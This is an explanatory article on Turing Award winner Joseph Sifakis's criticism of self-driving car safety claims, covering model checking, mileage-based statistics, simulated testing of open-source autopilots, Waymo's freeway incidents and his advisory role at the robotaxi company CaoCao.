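# Joseph Sifakis's Skepticism about Self-Driving Cars and Their Safety Claims

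## Who Joseph Sifakis is and how a machine is shown to be safe

Joseph Sifakis is a Greek computer scientist, based in Grenoble, France, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on automatically checking that computer systems are correct. He has criticized the self-driving car industry since at least 2019. He argues that cars able to drive themselves anywhere are much further off than companies such as Tesla promised, and that the distances manufacturers report, on the road or in simulation, do not prove a car safe. He wants an independent body, not the manufacturer, to decide whether a car is safe enough to use. He holds an advisory post in the industry himself, at CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis, or driverless taxis.

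Sifakis takes his standards from the engineering of aircraft controls and similar critical systems. His arguments are hard to judge without some idea of how engineers in that field show that a machine is safe.

### From Crete to self-driving cars

Sifakis described his career to the computer scientist Cristian Calude (2019) in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*. He grew up in Heraklion, studied electrical engineering in Athens and left for Grenoble in 1970, while a military dictatorship ruled Greece. He meant to study theoretical physics there but switched to computing the same year. His 1979 state doctorate set out the theory of what became model checking. By his account, the examiners thought it was nice mathematics but doubted that anyone could apply it.

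In 1993 he founded Verimag, a Grenoble laboratory that worked with industrial partners, including Aérospatiale, later part of Airbus. Aircraft makers were moving to fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and they wanted guarantees about the software. Sifakis also worked on satellite systems. He shared the Turing Award with Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson, who had developed model checking independently in the United States. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him an international member in 2024 and lists self-driving cars and autonomous telecommunication systems as his current research.

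Sifakis had left the field long before he won the prize for his work in it. He told Calude that in the mid-1990s he came to think verification was "somehow hopeless" as the sole basis for building complex systems. He turned to design methods that make a system correct by construction, in which engineers build it from architectures whose properties they already know. So he does not demand that every car be proved correct like a theorem.

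### Model checking

Model checking needs a model of the system, which lists the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. It also needs a precise statement of a property the system should have. A program then checks the property in every state the system can reach.

For example, a crossroads might have one light for north–south traffic and one for east–west, each either red or green, and the property to check is that the two are never green together. The controller starts with both lights red, turns north–south green, returns it to red, turns east–west green, returns it to red, and repeats. The checker takes the starting state, adds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable in one more, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Here it finds four states, counting the two all-red states separately because a different light turns green next in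 each. None of the four has both lights green, so the property holds however long the controller runs. If a button is then added that lets an ambulance crew turn east–west green at any moment, and the programmer forgets to turn north–south red first, the search soon reaches a state with both lights green, and the checker prints the steps that led there.

Before this, verification meant that a person constructed a proof from the program's text, and success depended on how clever the person was. Sifakis gave up some generality to automate the job, restricting it to systems with finitely many states, where the search always ends. Size limits the method because the number of states multiplies with every component. Twenty lights of three colors each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and the Grenoble group's first tool could handle 20,000 states. The result also holds only for the model. If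 a real lamp sticks on green and the model doesn't include that fault, the proof does not cover the resulting accident.

### Levels, domains and two kinds of autopilot

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does everything. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may request that the human take over. A level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but needs no human in those conditions. A level 5 car is fully autonomous and can drive on any road and in any conditions that a person could manage. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that level 2 systems are already widespread. Tesla's driver-assistance product Autopilot is one. Robotaxis are at level 4. Sifakis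 would rather the industry skipped level 3. He told Calude that the driver relaxes and reads a newspaper, and may not have time to take over when the car prompts him.

The "certain conditions" of level 4 are technically called the operational design domain. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the environmental, road and technical limits within which a vehicle is meant to operate normally. For a robotaxi, that might mean the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed, without snow. The paper's tests assume clear road markings, no temporary roadworks, other road users who obey the rules, and a car with sound tires and brakes. Any safety figure applies to the domain in which it was measured, so a good record in a dry, sunny city is rather weak evidence that the car would be safe on a mountain road in winter.

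The software that drives the car, the autopilot, comes in two broad designs. In an end-to-end autopilot, a single trained neural network turns sensor data into driving actions. A modular autopilot has separate parts for perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, planning a course and controlling the car. Sifakis favors the modular design. In 2019 he accepted machine learning for perception, where he considered it much more efficient than the alternatives, but he thought all the decision-making could rest on explicit models. The choice of design matters for safety because engineers can examine a planner written as an ordinary program separately from the cameras and the perception network, and perhaps prove things about it, whereas an end-to-end network has no separate planner to examine.

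### Proof, testing and coverage

Sifakis uses "verification" to mean proving, from a model of a system, that the system cannot violate a stated property. Testing, which means running the system on chosen cases and observing the results, can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that neural networks can only be tested, because nobody can explain how they work well enough to verify them. This is slightly too strong as worded, since researchers have proved limited properties of small networks, such as stability under slight changes to the input. Verifying that a network recognizes pedestrians correctly is a more basic problem, because there is no mathematical definition of a pedestrian to use in the proof.

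Testers of ordinary software have rules, called coverage criteria, for deciding when they have tested enough. Li and colleagues name the usual ones as instruction, branch and path coverage. A short program might make two checks, lengthening the following distance if the road is wet and slowing down if the car ahead brakes. One test, with a wet road and a braking car, executes every instruction. Branch coverage requires each check to come out both ways, which takes a second test with a dry road and no braking. Path coverage requires every combination of outcomes, which takes four tests here and more than a million for a program with twenty independent checks. Even full path coverage does not prove the program correct, because a path may work for one following distance and fail for another. But the tester knows what the tests have exercised and what they have missed. Sifakis's quarrel with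 the industry is largely about whether anything comparable is possible for a car in traffic.

### Counting miles without a failure

Where proof is out of reach, one can still drive the car a long way and count. Suppose the chance of a failure in any one mile is r. The chance of driving n miles with no failure is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5% and the car nevertheless gets through the n miles cleanly, one may say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below r. Solving for the distance gives

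n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for very small r, ln(1 − r) is practically −r. The formula assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, and that the car stays the same. A manufacturer that rewrites the software halfway through has, strictly speaking, tested two cars.

Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the policy institute RAND, applied this formula to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Google's test fleet, 55 cars at the time, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous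 mode between 2009 and 2015. One death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles, as calculated from Kalra and Paddock's more general formula.

They also arrive at a far larger number, 11 billion miles, which answers a different question. Here the hypothesis to be rejected is that the cars' fatality rate is equal to or higher than the human 1.09. The calculation assumes that the true rate is 20% lower, 0.872 per 100 million miles, and looks for the distance at which a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, while running no more than a 5% risk of announcing one that does not exist. With h for the human rate and a for the cars' assumed rate, both per mile, the distance is

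n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard statistical values for 95% confidence and 80% power. Recalculation gives 11.3 billion miles, in agreement with the published figure. Over that distance one would expect about 99 deaths from the cars and 124 from human drivers, and it takes numbers of that order to tell the two rates apart.

The summary table in *Driving to Safety* describes this as demonstrating a rate "20% better" than the human one. The 20% is an assumption about how much safer the cars really are, so a successful test would show that they are safer than human drivers, but not that they are at least 20% safer. If the true advantage were 5%, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

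Deaths are the hardest case because they are so rare. For commoner events the distances shrink to something that a real fleet can drive:

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
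| To show a rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### Sifakis's target for critical systems

In his 2026 paper, Sifakis asks that AI systems entrusted with safety-critical tasks fail at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or about once in 100 million hours. He sets this standard instead of asking them to match human drivers, and calls it "a level of dependability currently impossible to achieve with AI components".

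Sifakis does not convert the 100 million hours into miles. As a rough comparison, at an assumed speed of 30 mph they equal 3 billion miles. Human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles, so if "failure" means a fatal one, the target is roughly 30 times stricter than the human rate.

Newer road statistics barely change the result. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the target is again 33 times stricter, and the failure-free miles needed fall from 275 million to 272 million. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. That would give a factor of 31 and 294 million miles, but the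 first half of a year tends to be less deadly than the second, so the full-year figure is more reliable.

Sifakis does not define "failure" in this passage. If the word covers every dangerous malfunction, including those that only dent a bumper, his target is even stricter. A car could fall well short of that target and still kill fewer people than human drivers do, so missing it is not by itself a reason to keep a car off the road.

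Nobody could confirm such a rate by driving. The rule of three, which divides three by the rate, gives 300 million hours without a failure, or 9 billion miles at 30 mph. RAND's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars would need more than three centuries to drive that far. Makers of traditional critical systems rely largely on mathematical models of the design for assurance, and Sifakis expects that AI systems will not reach the same level of assurance.

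### His papers and interviews by date

- 6 September 2019: the oral history interview with Calude, in which he explains model checking and calls Tesla's certification of its own cars "like a joke".
- July 2020: *Autonomics*, written with David Harel and Assaf Marron, on the foundations that autonomous systems still lack.
- 2023: *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, with Harel.
- May 2024: *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, with Changwen Li, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang, on four open autopilots.
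- July 2025: the paper by Li and colleagues, which extends the tests to eight open autopilots and examines whether they are consistent from harder situations to easier ones and from one run to the next.
- September 2026: *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the fullest recent statement of his position.
- 23 October 2026: an interview in Chinese on simulated mileage, independent assessment and developers' liability, published by 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*.

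## Why he says full autonomy is far off

Driverless taxis already carry passengers, and Sifakis does not dispute that cars can drive themselves within set areas. He told 吴 in October 2026 that driving safely on all kinds of roads and in all conditions is a separate question, and one that still needs a great deal of work. He also denies that anyone can prove these cars safe, wherever they drive. 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思：百亿英里仿真里程证明不了Robotaxi安全*, quotes him as saying that without coverage criteria there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. That applies to the taxis now in service as much as to future cars.

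Sifakis gives no date for full autonomy in either October interview or in his September 2026 paper. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), he and David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, argue that incremental improvement of existing solutions cannot close the gap between automated and fully autonomous systems. This may explain why he gives no date, because if engineers are missing a theory, nobody can predict when they will find it. The lack of a date also makes his view harder to refute than a manufacturer's forecast.

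Self-driving service in set areas has grown large. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs commercially in 15 US cities and provides more than half a million trips a week, according to *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026).

### Tesla's deadlines and its cameras

Sifakis's 2026 paper calls predictions of fully autonomous vehicles by 2020 "completely wrong". In the abstract of a talk, Sifakis, in *Why is it so Hard to Make Self-driving Cars?*, goes further and writes that "all the optimistic predictions" went "utterly wrong". His main example is Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who has made many:

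- December 2015: "complete autonomy in approximately two years", as Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, reported. Fifteen months earlier, Musk had expected it to take five or six years.
- April 2019: Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Sifakis cites this one, from CBS News.
- July 2020: the "basic functionality" of level 5 by the end of that year. Ruffo (2020), in *Specialists Say Tesla Is Further Away From Level 5 FSD*, relayed the view of experts that such claims "border on the preposterous".
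- May 2025: hundreds of thousands of Teslas driving with no human intervention by the end of 2026, according to AP's *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas* (2025).
- May 2026: 90% of driving autonomous within ten years and perhaps within five, which Davies (2026), in *Is Elon Musk's driverless future timeline realistic?*, considers unlikely.

The 2015 promise was a strong one. Musk meant full autonomy with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver.

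Tesla opened a robotaxi service in June 2025 with remote operators and an employee in the front passenger seat, ready to press a kill switch (Electrek, 2025). The Autopilot product in its ordinary cars is still at level 2. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk told shareholders in early December 2026 that roughly 4 million of those cars have a computer chip with a hardware fault. The fault leaves the chip with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, instead of the planned share of about a third.

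Musk's missed deadlines show that he forecasts badly, but they are weaker evidence about how hard the problem is. The phrase "all the optimistic predictions" is also too sweeping. Korosec mentions that Google hoped to commercialize its cars by 2020, which was about right as a forecast of service in a limited area. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020.

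Sifakis also doubts that cameras alone are enough. He told 肖 that relying on a single type of sensing cannot guarantee safe perception, and that companies combining several types do better. He gave no figures and named no company, but Tesla is the best-known maker to use only cameras, though in 2015 its cars also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. If cameras and radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only once in a million. Darkness and glare hamper cameras but barely affect radar, so the misses are at least partly unrelated. But the software behind both sensors could fail to recognize an obstacle unlike anything in its training data, and then the second sensor adds little. Tesla's side usually replies that people drive with their eyes. That works only if software can interpret an image as well as a person can, which is the point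 in dispute.

### The five functions

In the 2015 interview Musk compared a car to a complicated elevator and said that driving does not take deep intelligence. Sifakis and Harel happen to use the elevator as an example of a machine that is automated but not autonomous. It receives unambiguous signals from its buttons and follows a fixed policy. An autonomous car, they argue, needs five functions that an elevator can do without. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, these would work roughly as follows:

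1. Perception turns the signals from the sensors into objects, such as a child on the sidewalk and a parked van.
2. Reflection builds a model of the surroundings and of what might happen next. The child may step out, and the van may hide another child.
3. Goal management decides which goals apply now. Avoiding the child outranks arriving on time.
4. Planning works out the commands that achieve those goals, such as braking gently and staying in the lane.
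5. Self-adaptation adds new concepts and goals when the car meets something its designers did not foresee.

The car repeats this cycle about every tenth of a second. Douglas (2019), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, reports the same list from a lecture in Heidelberg, where Sifakis said a system's level of autonomy depends on how well it manages the five functions. The 2023 paper calls the fifth function "knowledge management". In 2026 Sifakis treats adapting to the unforeseen as the hardest part, because the car has to recognize gaps in its own knowledge. His example is a car that detects that its map is several years old and sets itself the goal of updating it.

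Robotaxis perform the first four functions well enough to carry paying passengers. They depend heavily on people for the fifth. Engineers update the maps and retrain the software, and remote staff help when a car is stuck. Electrek reported that a former head of AI at Tesla made a similar point about Waymo, where humans remain "in the loop". A company can therefore run a useful taxi service with cars that lack one of the five functions, so the list works better as a definition of full autonomy than as a test of what can go into service.

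Waymo's trouble on freeways shows what can happen when this function is missing. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction areas in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area and drove between the cones. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 driving systems. According to Walford's description of the recall filing, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In Sifakis's terms, the first is a failure of perception and the second is a failure of goal management.

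Waymo's engineers changed the software, and freeway rides resumed in late July. On 5 November three cars entered another construction closure, on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles declared Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and service, from 11 November. As of 17 November the order was in force, and it will remain so until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other cities.

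Waymo says that the recent incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that its service on ordinary streets continues. The incidents are therefore little guide to how safe the cars are overall, but they are good evidence for Sifakis's narrower claim that success in one domain does not carry over to the next. Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights and are in some ways easier than the city streets where Waymo already drove.

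### Learned software and goals that must always hold

Sifakis argues that nobody can show that a trained neural network meets his target of one failure in 100 million hours. In his 2026 paper, he also questions how such software learns to make decisions through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a score, and adjusts itself to raise its average score. He accepts that this can work to some extent for transient goals, such as parking, which the car can drop once it reaches them. But he argues that a good average is not enough for invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, because they must hold at every moment.

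Suppose, using invented numbers, that a completed trip earns 1 point and a crash loses 10,000. A cautious driving style never crashes and averages 1 point a trip. A faster style earns 1.02 points a trip but crashes once in a million trips, which lowers its average by 0.01. Training favors the faster style because it still averages 1.01 points. The developer can raise the penalty until the cautious style scores higher, but no penalty, however large, reduces the score for a kind of crash that never occurs in training.

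He also warns that small error rates add up. He writes that language models that turn questions into database queries succeed less than 90% of the time, and that even at 90% they would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. This example is too pessimistic for driving. A car captures images of the same pedestrian many times a second and can usually recover from missing the pedestrian in one of them, while a wrong query gives a wrong answer.

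A more general objection is that a system can be more reliable than its parts. A short program, simple enough to prove correct, could check every planned move and brake whenever the gap ahead is too small. The trained planner could then make mistakes without causing a crash. This helps, but the program gets its measurement of the gap from perception, which is also a trained network. If that network fails to detect a truck ahead, the program approves the move.

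Sifakis's argument shows that self-driving cars cannot be proved correct, at least with current methods. It does not show that the cars are dangerous or that they will stay confined to set areas. Human drivers have no proof of correctness either, and they are allowed to drive anywhere.

### The hybrid design

Sifakis and Harel do not think that traditional engineering can solve the problem by itself. Designers of aircraft and trains try to list every cause of danger in advance and protect against each, but on an open road the list is endless. Planning ahead is difficult for a similar reason. Sifakis describes the task as a tree, as in chess, in which the car's possible actions alternate with the possible responses of everything around it, although road users don't take turns as chess players do. If the car has 5 options at each step and its surroundings can respond in 20 ways, there are 100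 outcomes after one step, a million after three and 10 billion after five.

End-to-end autopilots avoid this work by learning to drive from examples, but engineers cannot verify them. The hybrid design that the two propose uses neural networks for perception and explicit models for decisions, a division Sifakis already favored in 2019. Monitoring while the car drives would deal with dangers the designers did not anticipate. The design gives up some performance for trustworthiness.

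It is unclear how much more trustworthy his approach would make these systems. Engineers could prove things about the decision-making if they assume that the model of the surroundings is right. But that model depends on the neural networks, and Sifakis and Harel conclude that simulation and testing remain the only realistic way to assess a whole system. In 2026 Sifakis called the use of explicit knowledge to make up for weak guarantees "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution". He explains persuasively why both existing approaches fall short, but he has not shown that his own would do better on the road.

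He also claims that engineers are coming to agree with him. His 2026 paper describes a gradual shift from end-to-end solutions, "adopted very early on by the autonomous vehicle industry", to modular ones. This is doubtful for cars. The winners of the US military's robot car races in 2005 and 2007, from which much of the industry grew, used modular software. Some companies have since moved the other way. Tesla, for example, adopted an end-to-end network in the version of its consumer software that it released widely in 2024. The examples in that part of his paper are mostly language models connected to databases and reasoning programs. The trend may well be real for those systems, but it is weak evidence of what carmakers are doing.

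### Cars that are safe singly and fail together

Cars that are each safe on their own can still fail as a group. If four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, and each is programmed to let the car on its right go first, all four will wait forever. Computer scientists call this a deadlock, and testing any one of the cars alone would not reveal it.

Sifakis argues that robotaxis in American cities already fail in this way. He mentions cars blocking ambulances and a fleet that jammed an intersection for hours because each car followed its own logic. He told 吴 that cars need "collective intelligence" or "social intelligence" as well as the ability to avoid collisions. They may handle situations that human drivers find hard but struggle with ones that drivers find easy, which confuses and annoys the people around them.

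The jammed intersection is a less clear example than he suggests. The two news reports he cites for these incidents are about a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, which he does not mention. When traffic lights go out across a district, many cars with the same software face the same unfamiliar situation at once. Human drivers would respond in different ways, and some would get through. This weakness of fleets is arguably worse than poor coordination, because it affects every car at the same time.

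Still, this doesn't seem to show that full autonomy must be far off. Human drivers also cause traffic jams and sometimes block ambulances, and a company that controls its whole fleet can coordinate its cars in ways that no city can coordinate its drivers. But coordination gets harder as the number of cars grows and as more companies' cars have to deal with one another, so today's fleets are a poor guide to how hard it will be.

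### His post at CaoCao

On 29 June 2026, CaoCao appointed Sifakis chief scientific advisor of its AI Innovation Center. He will provide theory and methods for its self-driving technology and for AI systems it can verify, according to 新浪财经's *图灵奖得主Joseph Sifakis出任首席科学顾问，曹操出行加速AI转型* (2026). OECD's *Cao Cao Mobility Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Hangzhou* reports that CaoCao has begun testing remotely monitored cars with no safety driver on public roads in Hangzhou. 肖 reports that the company plans to expand its fleet from around a hundred robotaxis to 100,000 by 2030.

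In July, in a video address to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Sifakis set out three principles for trustworthy robotaxis. 封面新闻's *曹操出行首席科学顾问、图灵奖得主Joseph Sifakis亮相WAIC，阐述可信AI三大原则* (2026) summarizes them:

- Safe by design: engineers build safety into the vehicle from the start and do not rely on fixing problems afterwards.
- System coordination: a robotaxi service consists of vehicles, cloud computing, dispatch, communications and operations, and can be trusted only if they work together.
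- Runtime assurance: because open roads are always uncertain, monitoring, backup systems and remote support must keep the car within safe limits throughout each trip.

These principles follow from his older views. "Safe by design" extends his work on systems that are correct by construction, and in his 2019 lecture he had already criticized carmakers for neglecting it. Runtime assurance is needed because nobody can foresee every danger at the design stage. It includes remote support, so a person still steps in when the car cannot cope. Sifakis defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals without human intervention, so by his definition a robotaxi built on these principles is not fully autonomous.

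The principles contain no thresholds, so engineers cannot use them to decide whether a particular car is safe enough. A research project that CaoCao started on 21 October is more specific. It covers where a car may stop to pick up or drop off passengers, how they reach it, and how it behaves at the curb. TechWeb's *图灵奖得主约瑟夫·希发基思教授到访曹操出行AI创新中心* (2026) reports that the researchers will check simulated tests against tests with real cars. Explaining the approach to 肖, Sifakis said that driving consists of about 15 maneuvers, and that engineers can verify each one separately but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen maneuvers make 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, before anyone varies the traffic or the weather.

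His post at CaoCao is consistent with his skepticism about full autonomy, since the company is building a service for set areas, but it gives him an interest in how people judge the industry. Since his appointment he has criticized American companies' safety figures, rejected the type of sensing associated with Tesla, and called China's stricter rules a long-term advantage, all positions that suit a Chinese robotaxi developer. CaoCao (2026) also reports his opinion that its system "closely aligns" with the principles of trustworthy engineering, but offers no test results to support it. His September 2026 paper lists only Verimag as his affiliation.

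However, his main criticisms are older than the post. According to Douglas, Sifakis was already objecting in 2019 to black-box end-to-end designs, statistical evidence of safety and manufacturers certifying their own cars, so the praise for CaoCao deserves more suspicion than the criticism of its competitors.

The post is less consistent with the end of his 2026 paper, where he calls the idea that AI systems are "good enough" for some uses "a dangerous lure". He writes that we should not deploy a system where trust is essential if we cannot verify that it has the properties trust requires. By that standard, CaoCao should not put 100,000 robotaxis on the road, as it plans to do within about four years, until someone finds the method of proof that he says the industry lacks.

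## Why he says miles driven do not prove a car safe

When asked to prove that their cars are safe, manufacturers often cite the distance the cars have driven, in simulation or on the road. Sifakis objects to both measures. He argues that a simulated mile means nothing until someone shows how it relates to a real one. Real miles do provide some evidence about the car, but most are uneventful, and a car can drive a great many of them without ever having to avoid anything.

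### Simulated miles

Some American companies claim to have driven 10 to 11 billion miles in simulation without an accident. Sifakis, who named no company, told 肖 that this claim is, technically speaking, completely false. He wants companies to tie any such figure to real driving and to state the weather, the road conditions and how the vehicle was equipped. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 TechCrunch report whose headline says that Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation but does not mention accidents. Developers use simulators largely to find crashes, so it would be odd for a company to boast of an accident-free record in simulation.

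In his September 2026 paper, Sifakis writes that simulated mileage has "no technical value" as a criterion unless coverage criteria show that the simulation includes the many situations a car will meet. Those situations vary both in the layout of the road and in what the surrounding traffic does on it. Li and colleagues point out that Carla, an open simulator that many researchers use, has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps. A billion simulated miles on those maps would test a car on only those two roundabouts.

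Counting crashes in a simulator has similar problems. One automatic test generator, DoppelTest, produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in a crash. Only four of the 52 were distinct. The rest repeated them with extra objects that should have made no difference to the car. Simulated crashes can also make an autopilot look worse than it is. In 151 of the 192 crashes from another generator, the simulated traffic was at fault.

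Sifakis objects to mileage totals, not to simulation in general, which his own team uses in its experiments. Waymo describes a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The study is tied to real events, as Sifakis asks, and the number of miles simulated hardly matters. But it covers only crashes that human drivers got into, and the software may get into new kinds.

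### A car that never looks

On the highway, a car can follow the vehicle ahead for hours by obeying one simple rule about distance. Li and colleagues conclude that the incidents-per-mile figures that companies publish "may be superficial", and that what matters is how many conflicts the car met and how they ended.

They illustrate this with a car that joins a main road without looking. It is at distance xₑ from the merge point and holds a constant speed vₑ. Another car, on the main road, is at distance xₐ and holds speed vₐ. They can collide only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same moment, which requires

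|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

If the speeds are equal, this reduces to |xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d. With d = 5 meters, the cars can collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 meters or less, so the careless car passes any test in which they differ by more.

The paper gives no probability, but invented numbers can illustrate a rough one. Suppose the careless car starts 100 meters from the merge, and the other car is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 200 meters from the merge. They collide only if the other car starts between 90 and 110 meters from the merge, a range of 20 meters out of 200, so the careless car avoids a collision nine times out of ten without ever looking.

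A car that never looks has a 35% chance of getting through ten such merges without a collision, and about a 0.5% chance of getting through fifty. A modest amount of driving would therefore expose the problem, but it is much harder to expose in a car that nearly always looks. If a car overlooks the other vehicle in one merge out of 10,000, it will collide only about once in 100,000 merges. Real drivers on the main road also brake when someone pulls out in front of them, which prevents some of the collisions a careless car would otherwise have.

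### Why harder tests do not fill the gap

An obvious remedy is to skip the uneventful miles and test only the hardest cases. Engineers often do this. If a bridge holds the heaviest truck allowed on it, they don't need to test it with a small car.

Sifakis argues that this reasoning fails for autopilots unless they are rational and determinate. A rational autopilot, in his sense, passes every easier version of a test it has passed. If an autopilot is not rational, passing a hard test does not guarantee that it will pass easier ones. A determinate autopilot, restarted from any point of a maneuver it completed, completes it in the same way. If an autopilot is not determinate, a tester who has watched it complete a maneuver must still test it from each of the infinitely many points along the way.

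"Easier" needs an exact meaning here. In the tests that Li and colleagues devised, a car approaches a crossing or a merge. Another vehicle, which has priority, approaches at the speed limit, and a third stands still on the road beyond. The car can either wait, or accelerate through ahead of the moving vehicle and then brake behind the stationary one. From the car's own acceleration and braking, the team calculated the shortest distances at which going ahead is safe:

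- The moving vehicle must be at least as far from the crossing as it travels, at the speed limit, in the time the car needs to get there.
- The stationary vehicle must be at least as far beyond the crossing as the car needs to stop from the speed it has reached by then.

Moving either vehicle farther away makes the test easier, because any plan that was safe before is still safe. Calculating the limits also keeps the tests fair, since a test is worthless if no car could pass it.

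### The tests of eight autopilots

The team ran these tests in simulation on eight open autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL are modular, while InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end. The four situations were merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs and crossing one with traffic lights.

All four end-to-end autopilots and one of the four modular ones, Apollo, failed easier versions of tests they had passed. Where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. LMDrive was also inconsistent in a harmless way. It merged ahead of a car 35 meters from the merge point, but when the testers added a second car behind that one, at 45 meters, it stopped and waited for both. The failures on easier tests favor the modular design that Sifakis prefers, although four autopilots of each kind is a small sample.

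The most common mistake was to go when the car should have waited, because the autopilot overestimated its ability to get across first. Seven of the eight autopilots made this mistake in at least two of the four situations, and LMDrive made it in one, according to the paper's table of results. (In its text, all eight did so in at least two.) The mistake was most frequent at intersections with yield signs, where the modular autopilots made it in 47.5% to 61.2% of cases and Transfuser, the worst of all, in 71.5%. These percentages are not crash rates, and they come from cases the testers chose to be close to the point where the right decision changes from waiting to going. Such cases are rare in ordinary driving.

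None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. A car that always brakes at the same rate b needs v²/2b meters to stop from speed v, whatever it was doing before. But Apollo needed 26 meters more to stop from 27.5 meters per second (about 62 mph) when it began braking at that speed than when it had begun braking at 30 meters per second. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 meters. So a tester who has seen Apollo stop safely from the higher speed cannot assume that it will stop from the lower one in the distance it had left when it slowed to that speed.

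In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 meters from an intersection at 5 meters per second, with the other vehicle 27.6 meters away, and got through safely. The testers then restarted it from a point it had passed during the safe run, with the car already moving at 6.3 meters per second and the other vehicle 20.75 meters away. This time it accelerated more gently and crashed.

In simple braking and acceleration, developers could fix the problem by having the software calculate each step from the current situation alone. The paper offers no comparable remedy for irrational end-to-end autopilots, and says it is hard to imagine how designers could guarantee that such autopilots are rational.

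All eight are open systems used mainly for research. Waymo's and Tesla's software, which may be far better, was not among them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, which comes from the same open-source project as one of the eight. In simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan, it showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. No company could run a taxi service with such software, so its failures are weak evidence about the cars that carry passengers.

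People are not rational or determinate in this sense either. Someone who drives well through a snowstorm may crash on an empty road the next day while looking at a phone. An autopilot that lacks both properties could therefore still be safer than a person. But the experiments show that a tester can't assume an autopilot has these properties, and outsiders would need access to Waymo's software to check whether it has them.

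### Crash rates on real roads

The best reply to Sifakis is to set tests aside and count crashes on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did this for Waymo in July 2026. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

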